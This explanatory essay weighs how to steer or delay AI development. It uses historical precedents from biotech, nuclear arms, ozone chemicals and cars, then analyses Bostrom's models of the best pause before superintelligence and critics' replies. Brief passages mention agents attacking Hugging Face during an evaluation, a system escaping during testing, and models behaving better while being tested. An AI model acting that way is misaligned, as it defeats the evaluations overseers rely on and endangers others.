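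One way to tell steering from racing is to ask what a developer has delayed. Bostrom's definition calls for delaying some technologies and speeding up others, so a company that only speeds things up is following half of it. Such a company could still reduce the danger if its models helped defenders much more than attackers, but it should then be able to show that the gap between hazards and defences is closing. The number of people working on each side does not suggest that the gap is closing by itself. Todd estimates that a few thousand people work full-time on reducing the largest risks from AI, while more than 100,000 work on speeding up its development.

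### Are the defences arriving first?

Software security provides the clearest evidence so far, and it is mixed. According to Todd, Anthropic's Mythos model found flaws that people had missed for years, including one missed during 27 years of human review. Developers who find such flaws before criminals do can repair them first.

Finding a software flaw protects users only once someone has fixed it and they have installed the fix. Large companies have staff for this, and Microsoft releases fixes every month. But much widely used software depends on volunteers and small companies, who may receive reports of flaws faster than they can deal with them. Where that happens, paying for fixes would improve defence more than another tool for finding flaws.

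Attackers can also use AI to look for flaws. If AI doubled the number of known flaws and attackers kept exploiting the same share, they would exploit twice as many. Todd adds that security at the leading AI companies is still relatively weak. If someone stole a new model soon after training, defenders would have little time to fix flaws before attackers could use it.

Encryption is an example of defenders starting early. Sandberg describes how the US National Security Agency, Google and others worked on encryption that can withstand quantum computers before anyone had built one powerful enough to break existing encryption. The danger was unusually easy to foresee, and the new encryption does the same job as the old.

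In other fields, the defences are further behind. Todd says work on preventing engineered pandemics is unusually likely to succeed, but much of it is still neglected. Early job losses among young Americans are concentrated in work where AI replaces people instead of assisting them. Acemoglu and Johnson want to steer AI away from this kind of replacement.

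## What happened to technologies that were guided?

Governments, scientists and manufacturers have tried to steer dangerous technologies before. Four of the best-documented cases are genetic engineering, nuclear energy, ozone-destroying chemicals and cars. In each case, guidance may have shortened the harmful period or lowered its peak, or the improvement may have been coming anyway. Deciding between these explanations requires an estimate of what would have happened without guidance, and good estimates exist for only some of the four cases, with hardly any available for the others.

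### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the resulting recombinant DNA inside bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and in 1971 another scientist warned Berg that the bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg put off the experiment.

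In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would make bacteria resistant to more antibiotics or able to produce toxins, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but scientists appear to have respected it. The moratorium lasted seven months, until about 150 people met on 24–27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. According to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, they met to review the science and discuss how to deal with its potential hazards.

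The participants agreed to let most experiments resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this principle into detailed guidelines. The level of precaution depended largely on the source of the DNA. DNA from monkeys or animal viruses required stricter precautions than DNA from harmless bacteria, because it was more likely to carry something that could infect people.

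The guidelines combined physical and biological containment. Physical containment had four levels, from an ordinary laboratory bench to sealed cabinets behind airlocks. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria, and for riskier work no more than one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. The effects of the two barriers multiply. If one bacterium in 1,000 escaped and one in 100 million of those survived, only one in 100 billion would escape and survive. NIH banned the most dangerous experiments, including work with DNA from the deadliest germs.

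The rules loosened as evidence came in. Experts who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a germ that could cause an epidemic, and NIH scientists found that bacteria carrying the genes of a mouse virus rarely if ever infected mice. NIH relaxed the guidelines from the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. In 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

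In this case, control came before any harm, and no epidemic or known outbreak has come from these experiments. Nobody has a good estimate of how much illness the guidelines prevented, but the strict rules of 1976 probably prevented little, because the number of experiments grew enormously after NIH relaxed them and still no outbreak followed. The harmful period was short or non-existent mainly because the danger was smaller than scientists had feared. They could not have known that in 1974, and the precaution delayed most of the restricted work by no more than a few years.

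The moratorium was also easy to accept because little money was at stake. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* noted that the new techniques had no practical application yet, though it confidently predicted some. A company with insulin to sell might have found the moratorium much harder to accept. NIH's guidelines bound only the institutions it funded, and private companies followed them voluntarily.

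An encyclopedia article, *Asilomar Conference*, describes the meeting as a watershed in regulation but says its wider meaning is controversial. Critics complain that the scientists who wanted to do the research decided how dangerous it was. A few lawyers and journalists attended, but nobody represented the people who lived near the laboratories, some of whom soon demanded a say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months while a panel of residents studied the subject. The panel recommended allowing the experiments with extra safeguards, a conclusion close to that of the experts, which weakens the argument that the public had to be kept out.

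The organisers also kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. That made it easier to agree on laboratory safety, but the agreement did not address the people most likely to cause harm on purpose. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was beginning to use genetic engineering in its secret weapons programme.

### Nuclear technology

Atomic bombs killed well over 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main system for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, took effect 25 years later, in 1970. By then the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had built their own bombs.

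Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their civilian nuclear sites. In return, they get access to nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and research, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. The inspectors compare a country's records with the uranium and plutonium they find, and use cameras and seals to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. A government that diverts fuel to a bomb risks discovery before it has enough to build one.

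In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy made the best-known forecast of what would happen without such controls, saying that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Sweden, South Korea, Taiwan and others abandoned their programmes.

The difference matters more than the numbers suggest, because the number of pairs of countries that could fight a nuclear war grows much faster than the number of countries:

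pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Nine nuclear states make 36 pairs, and 20 would make 190. Most pairs would never come close to war, but each additional state adds officers, computers and warning systems that can fail.

Kennedy's forecast is a poor counterfactual, however, because he was warning of what might happen, partly to win support for a ban on nuclear tests. Many countries also had reasons to hold back that had little to do with the treaty. Bombs were expensive, and West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for countries without such ambitions being more willing to join. This suggests that the treaty deserves some of the credit, though nobody can say how many countries it kept from getting the bomb.

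The civilian half of the bargain also created a risk that countries would use the help they received to build weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Fuhrmann found that countries that received more civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Inspections had gaps too. Until the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq ran a secret programme at sites it had never declared. The agency gained stronger powers after the war. North Korea joined the treaty, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

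Above all, the treaty did little about the weapons that already existed. The world's arsenal kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads. Several false alarms occurred during those years. In November 1979, a training exercise loaded by mistake into American warning computers looked like a large Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles in flight, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. Both countries were following the treaty's rules on the spread of weapons at the time, and having fewer nuclear states would not have made either alarm less dangerous.

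Guidance probably lowered the peak of the nuclear danger by limiting the number of countries with weapons, but it has not ended the dangerous period, which has lasted 81 years. The global total has fallen to an estimated 12,187 warheads. Kristensen and Korda count about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute that publishes their work, describes arsenals as "expanded and upgraded". Slowing the construction of civilian nuclear power stations did not remove the risk from states' weapons.

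### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) became popular in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they are not flammable or toxic. But they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone.

Damage to the ozone layer began earlier than anyone knew. In *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026) ran a climate model 16 times from slightly different starting conditions to separate human influence from natural variation. They found that today's satellites could have detected ozone loss high above the tropics by 1957. The main cause was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent widely used before CFCs were. The loss was too small to show up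 in the total amount of ozone overhead, so it probably harmed few people, if any.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would destroy ozone. By 1980 some consumers and governments had given up CFCs in spray cans, but refrigeration, foam and cleaning solvents kept demand high. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In September 1987 governments agreed to control CFCs through the Montreal Protocol, 13 years after the chemists' warning and 30 years after the first detectable ozone loss.

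The treaty worked by several steps:

- **Limits that tightened.** The 1987 text only halved the use of the main CFCs. Later amendments ended production for most uses in rich countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010.
- **Substitutes.** Manufacturers moved to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage, and then to chemicals that contain no chlorine.
- **Trade measures.** Members could not buy the chemicals from countries outside the treaty or sell to them, so a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers.
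- **Money.** A multilateral fund pays the extra costs of developing countries. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $360 million is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and its secretariat says they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Most people hardly noticed, because governments ended a line of products without taking away the service it provided, such as keeping food cold. The few large companies that made most of the world's CFCs could also make the replacements, and DuPont, the largest, came to support international limits a year before the treaty.

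This case has the best counterfactual, because scientists can calculate what chlorine does to ozone. The NASA scientist Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC use kept growing by 3% a year, and about two thirds of its ozone was gone by 2065. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Industry might have found other reasons to abandon CFCs, so 3% growth for decades may be too pessimistic. But chlorine would have kept building up in the atmosphere even if emissions had stayed flat, because CFCs last for decades. The treaty both lowered the peak of the harm and shortened its duration.

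The ozone layer is still taking decades to recover. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats the 2022 international assessment's projection that ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, which is 79 years after the treaty. Levels of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by only about a third since their peak around 2000.

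A single year's ozone hole is a bad guide to progress. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American agency, attributes its size to unusual weather and reports that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had been as high as in 2000. Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) tested whether the recovery is real in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*. They compared observations with the pattern across heights and months that falling chlorine should produce, and found a match with 95% confidence.

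Instruments can also detect violations. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there then cracked down, and emissions fell again.

One gap in the Montreal Protocol has been harder to close. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because experts in the 1990s expected only 0.5% to leak. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that 3.6% typically leaks and find that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. They calculate that chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level around 2073, seven years later than if only 0.5% leaked.

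The replacements are one cause of that growth. The first chlorine-free substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them too. Factories make many of the next replacements from carbon tetrachloride, the solvent that started the damage. Each substitution reduced the harm overall, but regulators had to keep watching the new chemicals as well as the old.

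### Motor vehicles

In 1921, cars and trucks killed about 24 people for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. In 2025 the rate was 1.10, the second-lowest on record, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). Annual deaths still rose from about 13,000 to 36,640, because Americans drove about 60 times as far in 2025. At the 1921 rate, about 800,000 people would have died that year.

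A car killed an American pedestrian as early as 1899, and by the mid-1920s road deaths had reached about 20,000 a year. The federal government set no general safety standards for new cars until Congress passed a law in 1966. Between the mid-1920s and 1966, well over a million Americans died on the roads. The harm was plain, but carmakers and many officials blamed bad drivers, so most safety work went into driver education, policing and better roads. The lawyer Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* helped turn attention to the vehicles. The first national standards, which took effect in 1968, required seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash instead of spearing the driver.

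On the simplest comparison, federal regulation made no difference to the trend.

| Period | Deaths per 100 million miles | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1921–1966 | 24 to 5.5 | 3.2% |
| 1966–2025 | 5.5 to 1.1 | 2.7% |

The rate fell slightly faster before the law than after it. The law could still have helped, because the easiest gains may have come first. Early drivers had no experience and shared unlit, unmarked roads with horses and children. The rate had also risen between 1960 and 1966.

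Studies of particular devices give more direct evidence. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration compares crash outcomes for people in vehicles with and without each device. It estimates that occupants of the average vehicle on the road in 2012 had a 56% lower risk of death than occupants of the average vehicle in the late 1950s. Over the same years, deaths per mile from all causes fell by about 79%. The two figures measure slightly different things, but if they are roughly comparable, safer vehicles account for a little over half of the improvement in proportional terms. Roads, ambulances, hospitals and campaigns against drunk driving would account for most of the rest.

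Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) added up the costs and benefits of the federal standards from 1968 to 2019. According to the trade magazine Collision Repair, they found that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths and produced benefits of $17.3 trillion, at a cost of about $1 trillion. This is the best available estimate, but it probably overstates the effect of regulation, because some manufacturers fitted seat belts before the law required them and others would have followed as customers came to expect them.

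The economist Sam Peltzman objected in 1975 that drivers who feel safer take more risks, and he found that the resulting rise in pedestrian deaths cancelled the benefit of the standards. Later research has found much smaller effects, and total deaths per mile kept falling for decades. But pedestrians gained less from safer cars than occupants did, and the Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* links a more recent rise in pedestrian and cyclist deaths to the growing number of sport utility vehicles.

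Safety rules for new cars took years to have their full effect. *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies* (Kahane, 2015) credits seat belts with more than half of the lives that vehicle technology saved between 1960 and 2012. Yet in the early 1980s, about 15 years after belts became compulsory in new cars, only about one American in seven wore one. Use rose after states began to require it in 1984. Old cars also stayed on the road for years, so each new standard took a decade or more to reach most drivers. NHTSA estimates that vehicle technology saved 115 lives in 1960 and 27,621 in 2012.

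Regulation therefore sped up an improvement that had begun without it, and reduced the harm from cars but did not end it. The United States could have acted sooner, since doctors were calling for seat belts in the 1930s, but a law requiring cars to have them would have saved few lives then unless it had also made people wear them.

### What set the length of the delay?

| | First harm | Main control | Delay | Effect of guidance | Best counterfactual |
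|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | None known | 1976 | None | Probably small, because the danger was small | None |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1970 | 25 years | Lowered the peak | Forecasts of 15 to 20 nuclear states by 1975 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1957 (first detectable loss) | 1987 | 30 years | Lowered the peak and shortened the harm | Two thirds of ozone lost by 2065 |
| Motor vehicles | 1899 | 1966 | 67 years | Lowered the harm and sped up a fall already under way | 860,000 more deaths from 1968 to 2019 |

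Governments took longest to act on road deaths, the harm that was easiest to see. Americans could count them every year, but they came one or two at a time and each seemed to have its own cause. The ozone hole was invisible without instruments, but governments acted within two years because it was sudden, had one clear cause and threatened everyone. Job losses from AI look more like road deaths, since they are spread over thousands of employers and people can blame them on interest rates, managers or the workers themselves.

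These four cases also make guidance look better than it usually is. Scientists warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, when companies first added it, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021. A fair sample of guided technologies would include more failures like that one.

### How far does the comparison with AI go?

A small number of suppliers made control easier in most of these cases. Regulators could deal with a few chemical companies, three dominant American carmakers and the handful of countries that exported reactors. Biology had many laboratories, but most American ones depended on the same source of funds. AI resembles these cases while a model is in training, because only a few companies can train frontier models and they rely on chips from even fewer suppliers. The resemblance ends when a developer lets people download the model, because they can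 copy it far more easily than anyone could build another CFC factory.

Slow diffusion gave governments time to correct their mistakes. CFCs were on sale for more than 50 years before the ozone hole appeared, and although the first version of the Montreal Protocol was too weak to close it, its members could strengthen the treaty before most of the damage was done. Factories were also slow to electrify. Replacing a country's cars takes well over a decade, while a company can switch its customers to a new AI model in a day. That speed could also help regulators, because a company can correct a fault in a model it hosts far faster than a carmaker can recall a million vehicles.

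People could also adjust their approach to all four technologies as they learned from evidence. NIH relaxed its rules when tests showed less danger, and the members of the Montreal Protocol tightened theirs when measurements showed more. Officials can respond to much of the social disruption from AI in the same way. For example, they can track wages and hiring, try wage insurance, and change it if it fails. This approach may also work in the early stages of misuse, if the first attacks are small.

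Loss of control fits this pattern badly, because the first serious failure might leave no chance to correct it. Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison, and there people had to rely on officers such as Petrov making the right decision. Asilomar is a better model because scientists acted before anyone was hurt. Anthropic loosely based its 2023 AI safety levels on the levels used in biology laboratories. But biologists could still learn what they wanted to know after weakening their bacteria, whereas weakening an AI model makes it a worse product.

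The most important difference from AI is that none of these technologies contributed to its own development. Better CFCs did not help chemists invent new ones, and cars could not design faster cars. Regulators could therefore start late and still catch up. If production of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3% a year, as in Newman's simulation, it would rise by 47% in the 13 years between Molina and Rowland's warning and the treaty. If algorithms improved threefold each year, as MIRI estimates, the computing power needed for a given AI ability would fall by a factor of about 1.6 million over the same period, even without AI systems speeding up the research.

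Unlike earlier technologies, AI could also speed up the work of guiding it, by finding loopholes in draft rules or searching records for hidden data centres. But regulators would then depend on AI systems that may share the faults the regulators are looking for. An AI model can also sometimes tell when it is being tested and behave better until the test is over, a problem that did not arise when measuring how chlorine reacts with ozone.

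## How long a delay is worth its cost?

Delaying superintelligence gives researchers time to make it safer. But if superintelligence could cure most diseases, people who die during the delay will miss the cures. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses a series of models to find the delay that best balances the added safety against these deaths. He counts only the interests of people now alive, which philosophers call a *person-affecting* view. This choice surprised some of his readers because he is known for arguing that future generations matter enormously.

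### Launching now or never

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient, but the disease certainly will without it. About 170,000 people die every day. He therefore rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which people who refuse to play are safe.

In his first model, the world either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. Without it, people now alive have about 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch would kill everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when:

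(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds if x is below 97%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, x would have to be below 33%.

The 97% depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. Economists often discount later benefits, and Bostrom does so in his later models, usually at 3% a year. His formulas then give much lower limits for the same choice:

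| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest risk worth taking, no discounting | With 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| One chance in ten of 1,400 years, otherwise 60 | 79% | 19% |
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |

Without discounting, even someone who doubts that AI will greatly extend life should accept a high risk of extinction, because a small chance of an enormous gain accounts for most of the expected value. With discounting, someone who puts that risk at 50% should refuse to launch in all three cases. The highest acceptable risk rises again if life after launch is better as well as longer. If each year were twice as good, the 44% limit would become 72%.

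### A simplified rule for waiting

The first model leaves out the option of waiting while researchers reduce the risk. The following simplified version of Bostrom's timing model includes it. It assumes that life after a successful launch would be so long and good that the years before it hardly count, so people care only about their chance of being alive when a launch succeeds.

Let p be the probability that a launch would kill everyone, r the yearly rate at which research reduces p, and m the share of people who die each year. Waiting one more year raises the chance of a successful launch by about r × p. It also means that a share m of people die first, and each of them loses a 1 − p chance of benefiting. Waiting stops paying when the gain equals the loss:

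r × p = m × (1 − p)

p = m ÷ (m + r)

Suppose p starts at 30% and falls continuously at a rate of 20% a year. Bostrom's life expectancy of 40 years implies that 2.5% of people die each year. The best time to launch is when p reaches 0.025 ÷ 0.225, or 11%, which takes about five years. Bostrom's full formula gives 5.1 years.

For someone who counts all future generations, the main drawback of waiting is that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, might destroy humanity first. The yearly chance of this replaces m in the formula. If it is 0.1%, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the best time to launch is when p reaches about 0.5%, after about 20 years.

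| Launch after | Risk at launch | Chance that an average person now alive sees a successful launch | Chance that humanity does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 years | 11% | 79% | 89% |
| 10 years | 4% | 75% | 95% |
| 20 years | 0.5% | 60% | 97% |
| 40 years | 0.01% | 37% | 96% |

For the first five years, waiting helps both present and future people. After that, each further year lowers the chances for people now alive, while humanity's chances keep improving until about year 20. People now alive would do worse with a 20-year delay than with an immediate launch.

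But Bostrom's death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant 2.5% a year gives the right life expectancy, but most real deaths come in old age. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day amounts to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. At that rate, the simplified rule gives a best delay of ten to eleven years. The true best delay would be slightly shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older, but still about twice as long as Bostrom's model suggests.

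### What the full model recommends

Bostrom calculated the best delay for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. In each cell below, the first answer uses no discounting and the second discounts later years by 3% a year.

| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | at once / at once | at once / never | at once / never |
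| 1% | at once / at once | at once / 29 years | 14 years / 76 years |
| 10% | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9 years / 11 years | 14 years / 16 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.6 years / 4.6 years |

If research halves the risk every year, a delay of a few years is enough. If research doesn't reduce the risk, waiting only leads to more deaths, so the best choice in the model is to launch at once or never. Without discounting, launching at once is best even at a risk of 95%. The best delay is longest when the starting risk is high and research reduces it slowly, but still enough to justify waiting.

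Other refinements change the answer by a few years. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay with discounting is 11.3 years. It shrinks to 6.7 years if life after launch is twice as good as life before. Bostrom then accounts for most people valuing ten extra years less if they already expect to live for centuries, which lengthens the delay to 8.4 years. Even after that delay, the risk at launch is 21%.

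### A pause just before deployment

So far, research has reduced the risk at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help with their work. He calls this a "safety windfall", and expects it to run out as they solve the easier problems. His main example has four stages:

| Stage after the system exists | Length | Yearly cut in risk | Total cut by the end |
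|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.6 months | 70% | 30% |
| Second | 1 year | 25% | 48% |
| Third | 5 years | 5% | 60% |
| Fourth | no end | 2% | – |

A pause covering the first two stages lasts 1.3 years and roughly halves the risk. The same 1.3 years would reduce the risk by only 6% if spent earlier, when research cuts it by 5% a year. If a system were ready today, the best pause would be 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%.

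If developers can also choose how quickly they build the system, the best plan in the model is often to build it faster. In one scenario, where the system would normally take five years to build and the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best plan is to build it immediately if possible and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks a brief pause could do the most good in the final stage, when developers are scaling the system up and deploying it.

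These pause lengths follow largely from his assumptions. 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years keep recurring because he assumes that research slows down at those points. If the windfall lasted three years, the best pause at a 50% risk would also last about three years.

The model also assumes that the system itself can cause a catastrophe only at launch. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and evaluating systems is one of the main purposes of such a pause. If a much more capable system could escape during testing, or thieves could copy it, hurrying to build it would make that danger arrive sooner. Bostrom does consider that AI might make the world more dangerous before launch. If it doubled the death rate, the best pause at an 80% risk would fall from 6.3 years to 2.6. If new medicines cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would rise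 to 18 years.

Developers can use safety tests instead of a fixed date to decide when to launch. In Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe also has a 20% chance of failing each test. Developers launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after failures. In one scenario, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans when a system fails a test.

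### How pauses go wrong

Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, because nobody can simply set the date. He lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Several would make later pauses harder. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. If campaigners demand a pause, don't get one, and no disaster follows, people may ignore their next warning.

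A pause could also fail by moving AI development to less careful companies or countries, some of which might work in secret. A pause with an exception for national security would shift development from companies to armed forces, which have less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Bostrom also mentions the risks of overhang, surveillance and a recession that makes people more hostile to one another.

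A short pause could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Whenever the launch date arrives, the danger is immediate and most of the benefit is far away, so the people in charge postpone again. This could happen even if nobody behaves inconsistently. If the decision always belongs to healthy, middle-aged people, each generation of leaders may prefer to wait a few more decades.

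How likely these failures are depends on who pauses. A company ahead of its rivals can pause to use its lead for safety work. This kind of pause avoids most of the problems on the list and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But Bostrom puts current leads at a few months, which might be long enough for the first stage of the windfall but not the second. A government moratorium could last longer, with a greater risk of bureaucracy and military control. A worldwide prohibition could remove the military exception, but it would be the hardest to end because AI development would not continue anywhere. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited agreement for the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a set period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

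The best length of delay also matters for policies with other aims. Bostrom points out that taxes on data centres and laws against layoffs would slow AI slightly. This gives people who think AI is arriving too fast an extra reason to support these policies, and gives those who want it sooner a reason to help workers in other ways.

### Whose lives count, and who decides?

Interests differ even among people now alive. An 85-year-old may not survive a ten-year delay, while a healthy 20-year-old probably will. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore shortens the best delay. He rejects the idea that people have had enough life by 70. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of their last year of life in exchange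 for excellent health.

The most common objection is that the model leaves out everyone not yet born. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit added that it also misses much of what living people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view is not his overall position but may be part of a more complicated one. He also thinks governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Another reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

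A third reader reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. In a case with a 20% starting risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay for them grew from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%, and they could still expect to live about 1,000 years. The advice to launch quickly therefore depends on giving future people almost no weight.

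A second objection is about consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström says a solid majority of the world's population should give informed consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and he calls Bostrom's silence on the subject "shockingly elitist". Bostrom answered a similar complaint on LessWrong by saying that a patient deciding about surgery can still want an analysis of the risks, and that such an analysis is useful for AI too, whoever ought to make the decision. This justifies doing the calculation but leaves open who should decide. The surgery comparison also fails on this point, because a patient who agrees to an operation does not expose anyone else to its risks.

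Häggström also expects readers to take the paper as advice to rush ahead, and he accuses Bostrom of preparing to reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. When a LessWrong reader took the 97% as an acceptable risk, Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy. That distinction is real, but Bostrom blurs it in the paper, where he titles the table of these limits "Acceptable AI-risk" and calls high probabilities of catastrophe "often worth accepting" in the abstract. In that model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, although only the first could end humanity.

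Several readers doubted that superintelligence is the only route to much longer lives. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a longer delay, but said progress had been slow. He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he sees as another reason to pause late rather than early. His models include such medicine only as a variation and don't estimate how likely it is. They leave out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Those futures would make a risky launch less attractive even to someone who cares only about people alive today.

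### One extra year or an indefinite halt

Carlsmith is more favourable to delay, though he does not calculate a best date. In his March 2026 essay on restraint, he says safe development depends on progress in safety research, the ability to measure risk, and the ability to hold back capabilities. Holding back capabilities matters because safety research takes time, even if AI does most of it. He says opposing any slowdown amounts to saying "our plan is to die" in scenarios where humanity needs one to survive.

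Carlsmith believes that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would hold back a great deal as it approached very powerful AI, even allowing for the harm delay would do to people now alive, but he has doubts about what real governments can do. An international agreement that only stops development, which he calls "red-lighting", is simpler to design than one that also allows safety research and approves the next step when it is safe enough. To approve a new system, countries would probably have to show one another their algorithms, which they would resist.

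Under the simplified rule, the choice between these designs matters because a halt that also blocks most safety research brings r close to zero, so people wait and the risk hardly falls. Carlsmith disagrees with campaigners who want safety researchers to give up technical work and argue only for restraint. He also thinks the case for the available kinds of restraint could weaken as people learn more, even while a serious risk remains.

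Todd distinguishes most sharply between a short delay and an indefinite one. He is unsure that an indefinite pause is feasible or desirable, but says that one extra year has a "totally different cost-benefit", especially when AI can first speed up its own development. He thinks the resulting burst of progress might take only 3 to 12 months without a delay, and would ideally spread it over ten years.

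The simplified rule supports this distinction, even on Bostrom's assumptions about who counts and how fast people die. With a starting risk of 30%, a one-year delay is worthwhile for people now alive if it lowers the risk to 28%. But a 14-year delay would not be worthwhile for them even if it removed the risk completely, because too many of them would have died in the meantime. Someone who counts future generations could accept a much longer halt, as long as safety kept improving.

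Todd and Bostrom both want the extra time late in development, but Todd wants a year when AI begins to design its successors, while Bostrom wants a pause after developers have built the system they plan to launch. Todd's timing is safer if building or testing that system is itself dangerous, but researchers would learn more during Bostrom's pause if they need the system in order to learn how to control it. Developers could pause at both points, because the two are probably close together and even two years of delay would sacrifice far less than a halt lasting decades.

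### How fast would safety improve?

The answer depends most on r, the rate at which research lowers the risk during a delay. The table applies the simplified rule to a starting risk of 30%.

| Yearly rate of safety progress (r) | Best delay for people now alive (m = 2.5%) | Best delay counting all generations (0.1% yearly extinction risk) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 119 years |
| 5% | none | 55 years |
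| 10% | 4 years | 34 years |
| 20% | 5 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 4 years | 10 years |

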